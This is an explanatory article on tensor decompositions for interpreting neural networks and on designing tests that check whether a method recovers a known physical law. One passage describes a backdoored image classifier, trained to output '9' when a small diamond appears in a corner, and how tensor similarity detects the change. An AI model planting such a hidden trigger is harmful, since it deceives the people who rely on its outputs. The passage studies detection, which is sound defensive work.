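If only one input is present, the two squares cancel, so the two eigenvectors together describe a single multiplication. Reading them as two opposing mechanisms would be a mistake, like interpreting the cancelling components of a degenerate CPD separately.

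Predictions from these two eigenvectors have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual strength, or 0.76 at large values. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors leave out a good deal of the computation. Across many features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features.

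Those averages cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and they depend heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language results also have no counterpart to the masks. They show that a few eigenvectors predict a feature's activity, which measures faithfulness, but the features' meanings come from reading the text that activates them.

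Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. In a small language model, they needed about 6% more training data than SwiGLU, a popular alternative, to reach the same loss, but no more computing time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually making its activation functions linear during further training. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than it would have been after the same amount of ordinary training.

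### Stacks of layers

One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs. Adding a second gives products of four inputs, and a third gives products of eight, so the full weight tensor soon becomes too large to write out. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the stack as a tree of small tensors. As in a tensor train, the tensors on either side of a connection can be changed together without changing the network's output. The paper's algorithm removes this freedom by choosing perpendicular directions at each connection and ranking them by their contribution to the whole network.

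They applied it to a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set). The network was 85% accurate, compared with 87% for an ordinary network of the same depth. Removing about 70% of the directions did not reduce its accuracy. The low-rank structure was far less visible when they analysed each layer separately. The first connection then had 83 effective dimensions, compared with about 2 when they analysed the whole network.

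In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight, measured by norm, is in terms that multiply an input by a constant, so these layers mostly add patterns together. Dooms and colleagues used this to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they look like typical digits. The claim that the network is interpretable depends on judging these pictures by eye, unlike the accuracy after truncation, which is measured.

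Researchers may also want to know whether two networks, or a network and its simplified version, compute the same thing. Comparing weights directly can be misleading. For example, swapping the two sets of incoming weights in the small layer doesn't change its output, but the cosine between the weight lists (1, 2, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 1, 2) is only 0.64. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced tensor similarity, which compares symmetrised weight tensors instead and gives the two versions a score of 1. A score of 1 guarantees that one network's outputs are always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. The score can be calculated from the weights alone, and it equals the agreement between the networks' outputs on normally distributed random inputs.

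In one test, researchers trained a network that reads house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond in the corner. It did so 96% of the time, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers then compared saved copies of the network from before and after this training. The table shows how much more similar copies from the same period were than copies from different periods.

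| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best but requires knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detects the change without that knowledge and correctly shows which output changed, but not what triggers the change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they trace changes to specific components.

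Random inputs can also be a poor substitute for real ones. Tensor similarity correlated with the actual similarity of outputs at above 0.9 for eight of nine types of input, but at only 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10 and so many of the weights had no effect on the answer. The measure is useful for checking faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether anyone can understand the network.

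### Experts and equation solvers

A mixture of experts is a layer with many weight matrices, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the output for a given input. Stacking the matrices gives a tensor with modes for the expert, the input and the output. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a version that stores this tensor as a CPD. With $N$ experts, $I$ inputs, $O$ outputs and $R$ components, it needs $R(N+I+O)$ numbers instead of $N\times I\times O$. For 256 experts per layer in GPT-2, this reduces the number of parameters in these layers from 14.5 billion to 57 million.

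The researchers measured specialisation by removing one expert at a time from an image classifier and recording the relative loss of accuracy on each of 1,000 classes. Removing a perfectly specialised expert would reduce accuracy to zero on one class and leave the others unchanged. The score is the distance from this ideal, and its average fell steadily as the number of experts grew from 32 to 1,024.

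This is a causal test, but a lower score doesn't always mean more specialisation. An expert whose removal reduces accuracy by 30% on each of 100 classes scores about 3, while one that hardly affects any class scores about 1. The average could fall partly because each expert does less when there are more of them. Plots of individual experts are more direct evidence of specialisation, and they show the effects concentrating on fewer classes.

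The test also concerns experts rather than the components of the CPD. Each expert is a different mixture of the same $R$ components, so an expert can be specialised even if no component has a clear meaning. The researchers' correction to a classifier of celebrity photographs also concerns experts. They adjusted the classifier's output according to the gate's values, which raised its accuracy at recognising blond hair in men from 41% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy from 95.9% to 94.9%. For GPT-2, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* gives only examples, such as an expert that is most active on compound adjectives.

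Some solvers for physical equations are also CPDs by construction. For example, they may write temperature as a sum of products of one-variable functions of position, time and conductivity. One argument for calling these solvers interpretable is that their settings have plain meanings, since a finer grid gives higher resolution and more components allow a more complicated solution. This is a claim about the design, and it doesn't establish whether the individual factors mean anything.

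A simple case suggests caution. On a square plate whose edges stay at zero temperature, one cooling pattern is

$$\sin(\pi x)\,\sin(\pi y)\,e^{-2\pi^2\kappa t},$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which heat spreads and $t$ is time. The exponential is not separable in $\kappa$ and $t$, so a solver with separate factors for these two variables needs several components to describe one physical pattern, even if it solves the equation accurately.

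### Why a small error is not enough

Most networks apply nonlinear functions between their layers, so no single weight tensor describes them exactly. Researchers can still decompose a network's weights or activations into components and measure the reconstruction error, but a small error doesn't show that the network uses those components.

The error in reconstructing a network's weights counts every weight, including those that never affect the output on the data. For example, suppose a neuron computes $10x_1+x_2$, and $x_1$ is always zero, like a corner pixel in images of digits. A component that keeps only the weight of 10 reproduces 99% of the neuron's squared weights, but its output is always zero. Reconstructing activations has a similar problem, because a large part of them may have no effect on later layers.

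Zero error does not always determine the components. If a layer multiplies its input by the matrix $M$, all the exact factorisations of $M$ from the discussion of uniqueness reproduce the layer, so choosing between them requires a further condition.

### Parts that the network can do without

Parameter decomposition adds such a condition by requiring that the parts a network does not need for a given input can be removed without changing its output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with three aims. The parts should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple. To encourage simplicity, the method penalises parts that have high rank or span many layers.

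*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses the later version, in which each part is a rank-one matrix that responds to one direction in a layer's input and produces one direction in its output. A second network estimates which parts matter for each input. Training then searches for the most damaging way to remove the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, and adjusts the parts until even this removal has little effect.

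The matrix $M$ shows how this narrows the choice. Suppose that the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and write

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}5\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0), the second part contributes nothing, so removing it is harmless. The version built from (1, 1) and (1, −1) needs both parts for both inputs, so it is a worse decomposition by this standard. But if the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), that version would be better because each input would need only one of its parts. Variation between inputs helps determine the parts, much as the third mode does in a CPD, so the "right" parts depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

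Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered every mechanism with a small error. One of these networks computes more functions than it has neurons, so examining single neurons would not reveal the functions. Vigouroux and Sharkey reused this network with 100 input features. Decomposing the whole network gives 100 mechanisms for its first weight matrix, one per feature. They then searched for only the mechanisms that process features 5, 10 and 15, grouping everything else into a single part, and found exactly those three.

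Language models have no known correct decomposition to compare against, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked for consistency. They decomposed the parts of a small model that predict "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as" in Python code. Decomposing the two lines together gave 77 parts, and 69 of them closely matched parts from decomposing each line separately. Two runs from different random starts also agreed strongly. However, the best-matching parts from two earlier decompositions of the entire model had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, so the requirements don't always lead to the same parts.

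The most convincing evidence comes from an edit to a larger model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word representations. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been optimised for this edit, so the result shows that it correctly predicted something about how the model works.

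It is one easy case, though, involving short memorised phrases in a small model. Redundancy is another concern. If a network performs the same task in two ways, a method that favours few active parts may keep only one, because the output remains correct without the other.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation of a network can pass demanding tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

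They tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret each neuron in it as a logic gate. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "either input, but not both", and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the researchers replace those neurons' values with values from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

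Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Some of the explanations they count therefore differ only in which neurons they use, but explanations with different algorithms also passed. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

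Méloux and colleagues also examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Large language models may behave differently, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger networks.

### Does a unique decomposition solve this?

For some networks, CPD uniqueness is a partial answer. Suppose each of $R$ hidden neurons squares its weighted sum, and the neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent. The layer's tensor is a CPD in which those vectors appear in two modes, so two of the k-ranks add up to $2R$. Kruskal's condition then holds if the outgoing weights have a k-rank of at least 2, meaning that no two neurons have proportional outgoing weights. In that case, any other layer of this form that computes the same function with the same number of neurons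 must have the same neurons, up to order and scale.

With a single output, each neuron's outgoing weight is a single number. Any two numbers are proportional, so the condition fails. This is why choosing one output direction made the eigenvectors a matter of convention. Keeping several outputs can determine the factors, just as measuring twisted designs determined radius and thickness. Borsoi and colleagues review an extension to deep networks whose neurons raise their sums to a fixed power. The network's function determines all its weights, apart from trivial changes, exactly when the function of each pair of successive layers determines that pair's weights in the same sense.

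Having a unique description of the weights would eliminate some of the competing explanations. Consider two bilinear layers for XOR, the second with a constant as an extra input:

$$(a-b)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(a+b)(2-a-b).$$

Both give the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so a test based only on those answers can't distinguish them. But at $a=b=0.5$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Their weight tensors also differ, so decomposing the weights shows which of the two the network contains.

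The argument against treating tensor factors as what a network has learned is that a decomposition is unique only within a chosen form. The small layer that computes $4x_1^2+10x_1x_2+4x_2^2$ can be written in exactly one way as a product of two weighted sums, apart from order and scale, and in exactly one way as a combination of squares of weighted sums whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The product suggests that two conditions must hold together, while the combination of squares suggests a main pattern with a small correction, and nothing in the function itself favours either reading.

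Even when the factors are unique, they may be consistent with more than one algorithm. The layer $(a-b)^2$ has a single component, which suggests the rule "the inputs differ". Multiplying it out gives $a^2+b^2-2ab$, which suggests "count the inputs that are on, then subtract two if both are". The CPD yields the first reading because it uses fewer components, and the analyst has to assume that fewer components is the right standard. The theorems don't apply directly to ordinary networks, because their activation functions aren't polynomials.

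How much it matters that an explanation isn't unique depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that a non-unique explanation can still be useful if it makes correct predictions and allows control. The exchanged numpy and pandas completions are an example. A claim that a network has learned a law needs stronger evidence, because two explanations can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. A network trained on planetary orbits might have learned the law of gravity or only a rule that works for orbits like those in its training data.

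## How should a test for recovering a known law be designed?

A test of recovery has to measure more than predictive accuracy, because a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned the law behind the data. For example, Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses by a force, $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. It also explains falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

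### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

To find out what the network had learned about gravity, the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, using thousands of simulated systems with known forces. They then ran symbolic regression on five random samples of its predictions, looking for a formula that linked the force to the two masses and the distance. The five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, so the distance had no effect.

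The search could also return wrong formulas because it was too weak to find the right one. Vafa and colleagues ruled this out with a positive control, a case in which the right answer should appear. They gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, ran the same search on its force predictions, and recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The five formulas suggest that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law or any other simple law that the search could find. They don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because all the samples came from one network, and a formula search on inaccurate predictions can easily return a different formula each time.

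A test like this can also require information that the data don't contain. In the main simulations, a planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so that mass can't be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to vary within each system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but it still gave an incorrect force law, proportional to $m_1e^{-r}$.

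A network trained to predict needs to learn only what helps its predictions. Vafa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. When a network got the board wrong, its version often had the same legal moves as the real one.

### Changing the network changes the law it learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design and made three changes. First, they represented coordinates as ordinary numbers. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Second, they added small random errors to the past positions during training, which made the network more robust to its own errors when predicting many steps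 ahead. Third, they limited how many past positions the network could use.

They trained these networks on simpler data, in which a single planet orbits a fixed sun. They then used linear probing, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's activations can reproduce known physical quantities.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
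| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two, it could not, and its activations contained the force instead. The network with 100 positions also predicted future positions more accurately, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked Kepler's description over Newton's.

Part of the probing result follows from arithmetic. If $x_t$ is a planet's position along one axis at time step $t$, its acceleration is approximately

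$$\frac{x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

which is a weighted sum of three successive positions. A network that predicts $x_{t+1}$ accurately and keeps the last two positions in its activations will therefore let a linear probe find the force along each axis, whether or not it computes a force. This doesn't explain how a probe could find the overall strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. But even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the force in its activations and check that the predicted path bends accordingly.

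Limiting the network to two successive positions also gives it part of the answer, because those positions determine a planet's location and velocity, the only inputs Newton's equation needs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about a network with Keplerian orbits built into its design, because the network's success depends on assumptions that arguably already contain some of Kepler's insight.

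### When the method contains the answer

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that an algorithm had discovered laws of motion from measurements, such as the energy formula of a double pendulum, without any prior knowledge of physics. The algorithm generated formulas and kept those with the best scores. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that the published score for systems with more than two variables gives every formula the same value, so it cannot be used to pick out the correct one. They suggested a modified score that the algorithm might have used instead. The modified score works, but it gives the best value to formulas that satisfy a consequence of Newton's or Hamilton's equations of motion, so it relies on prior knowledge of physics.

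A more recent method has both problems in one example. *Discovering Scaling Exponents with Physics-Informed Müntz-Szász Networks* (N'guessan and Kim, 2026) describes a network whose adjustable parameters include the exponents of power laws. In one test, the network had to find the exponent for a physical field near a 270-degree corner, where the correct value is 2/3. Every exponent satisfies the field equation, so the equation alone could not determine the correct one, and the network's answer was off by 14.6%. N'guessan and Kim then added a penalty that is zero only at exponents the boundary allows, such as 2/3, 4/3 and 2, and the error fell to 0.009%.

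This is a sensible way to solve the equation, but the extra precision comes from the penalty, so it doesn't show that the network could find an unknown exponent. The tests on noisy and sparse data, where the method recovered single exponents to within 1–5%, are a better guide to whether it could.

### Nine steps

These cases suggest a procedure for testing whether tensor factors recover a known law.

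| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Derive the law's factors and set a tolerance | Finding an explanation for whatever curve appears |
| 2. Plant right and wrong factors in artificial data with the same gaps and noise | Using a design or score that can't tell them apart |
| 3. Choose the number of components without looking at the law | Adjusting the model until it looks right |
| 4. Fit from many random starts | Interpreting one of several equally good fits |
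| 5. Score the shape of each factor | Accepting any curve that goes in the right direction |
| 6. Compare with null models and simpler models | Crediting the decomposition with what averages already show |
| 7. Predict levels left out of the fit | Mistaking a good fit for a general law |
| 8. Change one variable alone in a new experiment | Mistaking a variable that changes along with the cause for the cause |
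| 9. Report every result | Publishing only the successes |

Suppose an engineer wants to test whether a CPD can recover the cantilever law, $k=Ewh^3/(4L^3)$. She makes 81 beams, one for every combination of three materials, three widths, three heights and three lengths. The three values of each variable are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and each stiffness measurement has an independent random error of 5%.

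### Fixing the prediction first

The law gives one component whose factors have log-log slopes of 1, 1, 3 and −3, as derived earlier. The engineer also has to check that the law applies to her beams. With heights of 1, 2 and 4 mm and lengths of 100, 200 and 400 mm, shear adds at most about 0.1% to the deflection. If the lengths were 10, 20 and 40 mm, shear would add about 12% for the thickest, shortest beams. The slope for height would weaken from −3 to about −2.8 for those beams, so even a method that recovered the factors perfectly would appear to fail.

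*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of deriving predictions from theory. It trained transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, the network received only one symbol, which combined the outputs of all five. To predict the next symbol, it had to keep track of every process. The state of each process consists of three numbers with a fixed total, so two of them are free.

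A network could store the joint state as a 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 table with 243 entries, of which 242 are free. When the processes are independent, this table has rank one, so five short lists with 5 × 2 = 10 free numbers contain the same information. The theory therefore predicted that the activations would vary in 242 dimensions if the network stored the table and in 10 if it stored the lists.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The full table would have needed 135 dimensions to reach 95%, and the network before training needed about 100. Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. Each process mainly affected its own two dimensions, which were nearly perpendicular to those of the others. The count of 11 clearly favours the lists, even though it isn't an exact match, because the two predictions were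 so far apart.

Varying the inputs shows how the activations respond, but not whether the network relies on those dimensions for its predictions.

### Rehearsing on planted factors

Before testing real beams, the engineer calculates the 81 stiffnesses from the formula, adds 5% errors, deletes the cells she doesn't plan to measure and runs the whole analysis. If it can't recover the slopes from these numbers, she couldn't conclude anything about the law from a failure on real beams. She then repeats the simulation with $h^2$ instead of $h^3$. If the analysis still reports a match, the score is useless, as it was in the case Hillar and Sommer examined.

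Testing a method on data with planted components can reveal errors that would go unnoticed in real data. *Structure-revealing data fusion* used two linked data sets, with one component shared and one belonging to each set alone. Across 100 fits from random starts that all reached the same lowest error, the first model's weights varied too much to show which component was shared. A second model, which penalised unnecessary components, recovered the correct structure.

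### Choosing and repeating the fit

The engineer can choose the number of components by the error on held-out beams or by how well the factors recur in subsets of the data, but she shouldn't choose it by how interpretable the factors look. *Extracting host-specific developmental signatures from longitudinal microbiome data* describes choosing the number by both interpretability and replicability across random subsets of people. That is reasonable when exploring, but in a recovery test the model that looks most interpretable will tend to be the one that resembles the expected law. If the error on held-out beams is lower with two components than with one, the engineer should report that the one-component prediction failed instead of going back to one.

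A fit can be stable across different starting points but less stable across subsets of the data. In *Revealing subject-specific temporal patterns from longitudinal data*, a CPD of allergy measurements gave the same solution from different starts, but its patterns recurred less reliably across subsets of the subjects than those of two related models. The researchers still used the five-component CPD for comparison because its components grouped the allergens sensibly, but they warned that it was less replicable.

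### How precisely can 81 beams measure an exponent?

Each height occurs in 27 of the 81 beams. Averaging the logarithms of their stiffnesses reduces the random error from 0.05 to $0.05/\sqrt{27}\approx0.0096$. On a log scale, the three heights are evenly spaced, so the best-fitting slope depends only on the averages for the smallest and largest heights, which are $\ln 4$ apart. Its standard error is

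$$\frac{\sqrt2\times0.0096}{\ln4}\approx0.01.$$

If the law is right, about 95% of such experiments will give a slope between 2.98 and 3.02. An exponent of 2 would be about 100 standard errors away. Exponents of 2 and 3 both pass the check "stiffness rises with thickness", and both pass the usual cosine check, as with the earlier beams.

A least-squares CPD of the raw stiffnesses is less precise. The stiffest beam is 65,536 times as stiff as the most flexible one, and the errors grow with stiffness, so a few stiff beams dominate the fit. By the weighted-average formula for a CPD factor, the 27 beams at each height then provide only as much information as about 2.7 equally weighted beams. The standard error of the slope rises to about 0.03, which is still easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 3 from a slope of 2. Minimising the relative errors instead would restore the precision.

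All this assumes independent errors. If the printer makes every 1 mm beam 1.05 mm thick, all 27 of those beams will be about 16% too stiff, and the slope will come out near 2.89. Averaging more beams won't help, but measuring their real thickness will. The tolerance should therefore allow for such errors as well as random noise.

### What simpler explanations achieve

If the engineer shuffles the stiffnesses among the beams, the slope for height will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The averages for the three heights will still rise in order about one time in six, but a slope near 3 will almost never occur. Scoring the shape of the relationship, rather than only the order, therefore makes the comparison with a null model much stricter.

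The simplest serious baseline is a main-effects model, which adds up the average effect of each variable. Applied to the raw stiffnesses, it explains only about 40% of the variance, while a one-component CPD explains nearly all of it, which shows that the effects multiply. But a main-effects model of the logarithms fits just as well as the CPD and gives the same slopes, so the engineer could recover the law without a tensor decomposition. To show that the decomposition adds something, she would need data that require several components, such as the fluorescence of a mixture.

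### Withheld levels

Predicting the stiffness of randomly withheld beams is a fairly easy test, because the data used for the fit include other beams with the same height. Predicting stiffness at a height that was never measured is harder. A CPD can't do this by itself, since it has no entry for that height, but the fitted power law can. With an exponent of 3, it predicts that going from 4 to 8 mm will multiply the stiffness by 8, while a quadratic law predicts a factor of 4.

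A new material needs a different approach, because the cantilever law doesn't predict how stiff a material is. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* In one task, about how crystals bend light, a language model develops a formula on 11 materials and has to apply it to three others. Some measurements of each new material set its constants, and the rest test the formula. Similarly, the engineer could use two beams of a new plastic to estimate its stiffness and then predict the results for the other 25.

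Predicting withheld data well doesn't prove that a formula is a law. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas that different language models had proposed for the same problem. The formula that predicted better was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. On one nuclear-physics problem, a language model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

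### Which claims need an intervention?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about neural networks using three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- An association means that some activations predict whether the model will refuse. It doesn't show that they cause the refusal.
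- An intervention changes those activations and checks whether refusals become more common. It supports a causal claim for the kinds of request tested, but doesn't show that this is the only mechanism.
- A counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a request it answered if its activations had been different. This usually requires further assumptions about what stays the same.

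Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at the next level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it reflects loose wording as much as faulty research.

What an intervention can show depends on what the researcher changes. Removing a component from a fitted CPD changes its predictions by exactly that component's contribution, so the result provides no evidence about beams. Removing a component from a neural network can show that the network depends on it. To show that thickness causes stiffness, a researcher has to change the thickness of a beam.

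The 81-beam experiment already does this, because the engineer sets every variable herself. But other properties might change with thickness. If the plastic cures harder in thicker beams, for example, the fitted slope will include that effect. To check, she could measure the stiffness of a 4 mm beam, mill it down to 2 mm and measure it again. The stiffness should fall to an eighth if the law holds, or to a quarter if the exponent is 2. With 5% error in each measurement, this test gives the exponent to within about 0.1, which is enough to distinguish 3 from 2.

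Collections of published results, such as the electrospinning data, can't support the same claim as directly because laboratories differ in more than one variable at once.

### Reporting failures

A correct law can still fail a check by chance. If the engineer tests four independent slopes, and each has a 5% chance of falling outside its range, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. She can bring this down to about 5% by widening the ranges beforehand so that each slope has only a 1.25% chance of falling outside. If she widened a range only after a slope fell outside it, that check could no longer count against the law. Readers also need to know how many transformations, component counts and data sets she tried.

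Different kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| An expert recognises the curve | The factor is readable |
| The model predicts randomly withheld cells | The model works for similar cases |
| The factors recur across starts and subsets | The data and the chosen model form determine the factors |
| A probe finds a quantity in a network's activations | The information is present in the network |
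| Altering a component changes a network's output as predicted | The component is faithful to the network on the inputs tested |
| The analysis recovers planted factors and rejects wrong ones | The method can detect this law in data like these |
| Null models rarely match the result | The properties that the null models keep don't explain the pattern |
| The slopes match values derived beforehand | The law describes the data over the tested range |
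| The fitted law predicts withheld levels | The law also holds at those levels |
| Changing one variable alone has the predicted effect | The variable causes the change, under the conditions tested |

### Do tests on known laws say anything about unknown ones?

One objection to such a test is that it only recovers what is already known, such as the stiffness of a beam. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying that a model has learned an expected concept and discovering an unexpected one. An analyst who knows the law knows which variables to choose, whether to take logarithms and what to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their probes, which can find only quantities that someone thought to look for.

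Research on language models shows that this concern is real. Huang and colleagues first tested whether 14 models could write down published formulas given only a description of the variables. All 14 succeeded on 11 of the 118 problems, and none succeeded on 46. The researchers then changed the formulas, for example by adding a term, and let the models run simulated experiments. The models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts on the 11 familiar problems and 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones, but they recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of attempts, regardless of how familiar the original was. On a problem based on Beer's law, all 14 models recovered the published form, but none recovered the complete altered law.

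The analyst knows the textbook laws, even though the CPD isn't given them, so the best response to the objection is to test on laws the analyst can't know. A colleague could prepare 20 artificial tables, some with a height exponent of 3, some with 2.6, some with an extra term and some with no law at all. The analyst would have to report an exponent for each table or conclude that there isn't one. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, using simulated worlds with hidden kinds of particle, extra dimensions or forces that change over time.

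Blind tests should also score the evidence separately from the answer, because when a law is unknown, nobody can tell whether an unsupported guess is correct. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) does this for language models exploring a world with altered physics. Claude Opus 5 described the altered laws correctly in 16.7% of cases but never had adequate evidence for them. GPT-6 Astra was correct in 19.0% of cases and had both a correct law and adequate evidence in 16.7% of cases.

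Failing a known-law test is more informative than passing one. If a method can't recover a cubic law from careful measurements of 81 beams, there is little reason to trust its curves for electrospun fibres. Passing supports using the method on laws of a similar form, with similar noise and gaps in the data, but a CPD that correctly finds the exponent of 3 for beams will still split three springs in series, a single process, into two components.
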